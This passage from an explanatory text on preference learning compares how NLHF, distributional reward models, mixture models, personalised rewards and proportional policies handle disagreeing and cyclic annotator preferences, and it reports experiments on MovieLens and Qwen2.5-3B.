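All the methods above work from average win rates. Suppose one response wins half its comparisons against every opponent, while another wins 90% against half of them and 10% against the rest. Both average 50%, so NLHF treats them as equally good. In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) object that the average hides the difference between a polarising response and one that most people find acceptable. They keep the game but replace the average with a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes. They report safer responses with no significant loss in win rate.

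In distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed in 2023, the reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each response and how likely each score is. The probability that response A beats response B is the chance that a score drawn at random from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's. A response that some people love and others hate can have a wide range of scores, while one that everyone finds acceptable has a narrow range.

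A developer can then rank responses by the low end of the range instead of the average. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on a dataset that combined judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness. Ranking by the low end made the model less likely to favour harmful answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training.

This method can't represent a cycle if the ranges are all bell curves, because the response with the higher average then always wins more than half the time. If the ranges can have any shape, they can form a cycle in the same way as nontransitive dice. But the draws are independent, and three independent dice can't each beat the next more than about 62% of the time. The method therefore still can't reproduce the symmetric cycle, in which each response beats the next 67% of the time.

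### Mixtures and personalised rewards

A mixture model learns several reward functions and the share of annotators who follow each. For the five annotators, three functions with weights of 40%, 20% and 40% can reproduce the cycle almost exactly. Chawla and colleagues used the same kind of mixture to describe inconsistent choices by language models.

The mixture doesn't settle what the policy should do. One proposal is to make the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible. If a favourite is worth two points, a second choice one and a last choice zero, this rule has the policy choose A, B and C a third of the time each, which gives every group an average of one point. The rule ignores group size, so the lone annotator who ranks B first counts as much as each group of two. Adding up everyone's points instead would be the Borda count again, which chooses A.

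Personalised rewards give each user a different policy, so the system doesn't have to choose one option for everyone. Two of the five annotators would get A, one would get B and two would get C, which leaves no cycle to resolve. But the system has to learn what a new user wants from very little data. Some decisions also affect other people, so they can't depend only on the preferences of the person asking. One example is whether a chatbot should explain how to make a weapon.

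Kim and colleagues point out that methods for serving several groups usually need to know which group each annotator belongs to, and preference datasets rarely include this. Pooled comparisons often can't reveal it. Consider two populations:

- Half the annotators rank A, B, C and half rank C, B, A.
- Half rank B, A, C and half rank C, A, B.

Every comparison is a 50–50 tie in both populations, so their preference matrices are identical. But half the first population ranks A first, while nobody in the second does.

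### Giving each group its share

Kim and colleagues give each response a probability in proportion to its lowest win rate in the matrix. This rate is an upper limit on the share of annotators who rank the response first. For example, if A wins only 40% of its comparisons with C, at most 40% of annotators can rank A first.

For the five annotators, the limits are 40% for A, 20% for B and 40% for C. They add up to 100%, so the policy uses them as its probabilities, which match the shares of annotators who rank each response first. In the two tied populations, every limit is 50%, so each response gets a probability of one-third. The probability of each group's favourite is then at least two-thirds of the group's share of the population. In general, this guaranteed fraction is 1 divided by the sum of the limits.

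Proportionality conflicts with majority rule. If 51% of annotators prefer one of two responses, NLHF without a KL penalty always gives that response, and it switches to always giving the other if two annotators in a hundred change their minds. The proportional policy gives the responses 51% and 49% of the time. Kim and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee every group some fixed fraction of its share and also always choose a Condorcet winner. They add a setting that shifts the policy gradually from proportionality to majority rule. At the majority end, the policy chooses the response with the highest limit, as the Leader does in the Stackelberg game.

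Which goal is better depends on the question. Reflecting a range of tastes seems reasonable when people ask for a poem, and there is little reason for a narrow majority to decide every answer. But if people ask about the safe dose of a medicine and 5% of annotators preferred a wrong answer, a policy that gives that answer to 5% of users is dangerous. Majority rule does better in that case, but only if most annotators are right.

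Their experiments show what proportionality costs. The first used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from MovieLens, a film-rating website. The researchers drew 100,000 comparisons from these rankings and measured how often each policy's choice beat a random film:

| Method | Win rate | Worst-served group's share, relative to its size |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 78% | 0% |
| NLHF | 77% | 0% |
| Proportional | 60% | 49% |

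The comparisons are sampled from real people's rankings rather than collected directly. RLHF and NLHF concentrate on the most popular films, so they never recommend some people's favourites. The proportional method recommends every group's favourite at least about half as often as the group's size would justify.

Kim and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B on 52,000 general prompts, with GPT-4.1 simulating groups that preferred different writing styles. Under their method, the worst-served group received 50% of its proportional share, compared with 38% under DPO. The win rate against the starting model was 84%, compared with 85% for DPO. When the simulated groups differed in expertise, the two methods scored almost the same on both measures.

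### Asking each annotator for two comparisons

Linking each annotator's answers across several comparisons can distinguish populations that pooled comparisons can't. Suppose each annotator in the two tied populations compares A with B and then B with C. In the first population, everyone chooses B exactly once, while in the second, half choose B both times and half never do. Each comparison alone is a tie in both populations, but any one annotator's two answers are enough to tell the populations apart.

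With three responses, two comparisons per person are enough to measure how often a given response is the favourite. For A, the developer asks the same people to compare A with B and A with C, then counts how many choose A both times. Two of the five annotators would do so. With ten responses, this would take nine comparisons per person. The two-comparison result that Halpern and colleagues describe avoids this increase by relying on assumptions about the responses' features.

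The extra information doesn't necessarily require more labels. A developer could ask half as many people for two comparisons each, although a smaller sample represents the population less accurately. The dataset also has to record which annotator gave each answer, because pooling the answers erases the pattern. When annotators rank several responses to a prompt, as they did for InstructGPT, the developer has several linked comparisons from each person. Converting the rankings into separate pairs and fitting one reward model to all of them discards the links.
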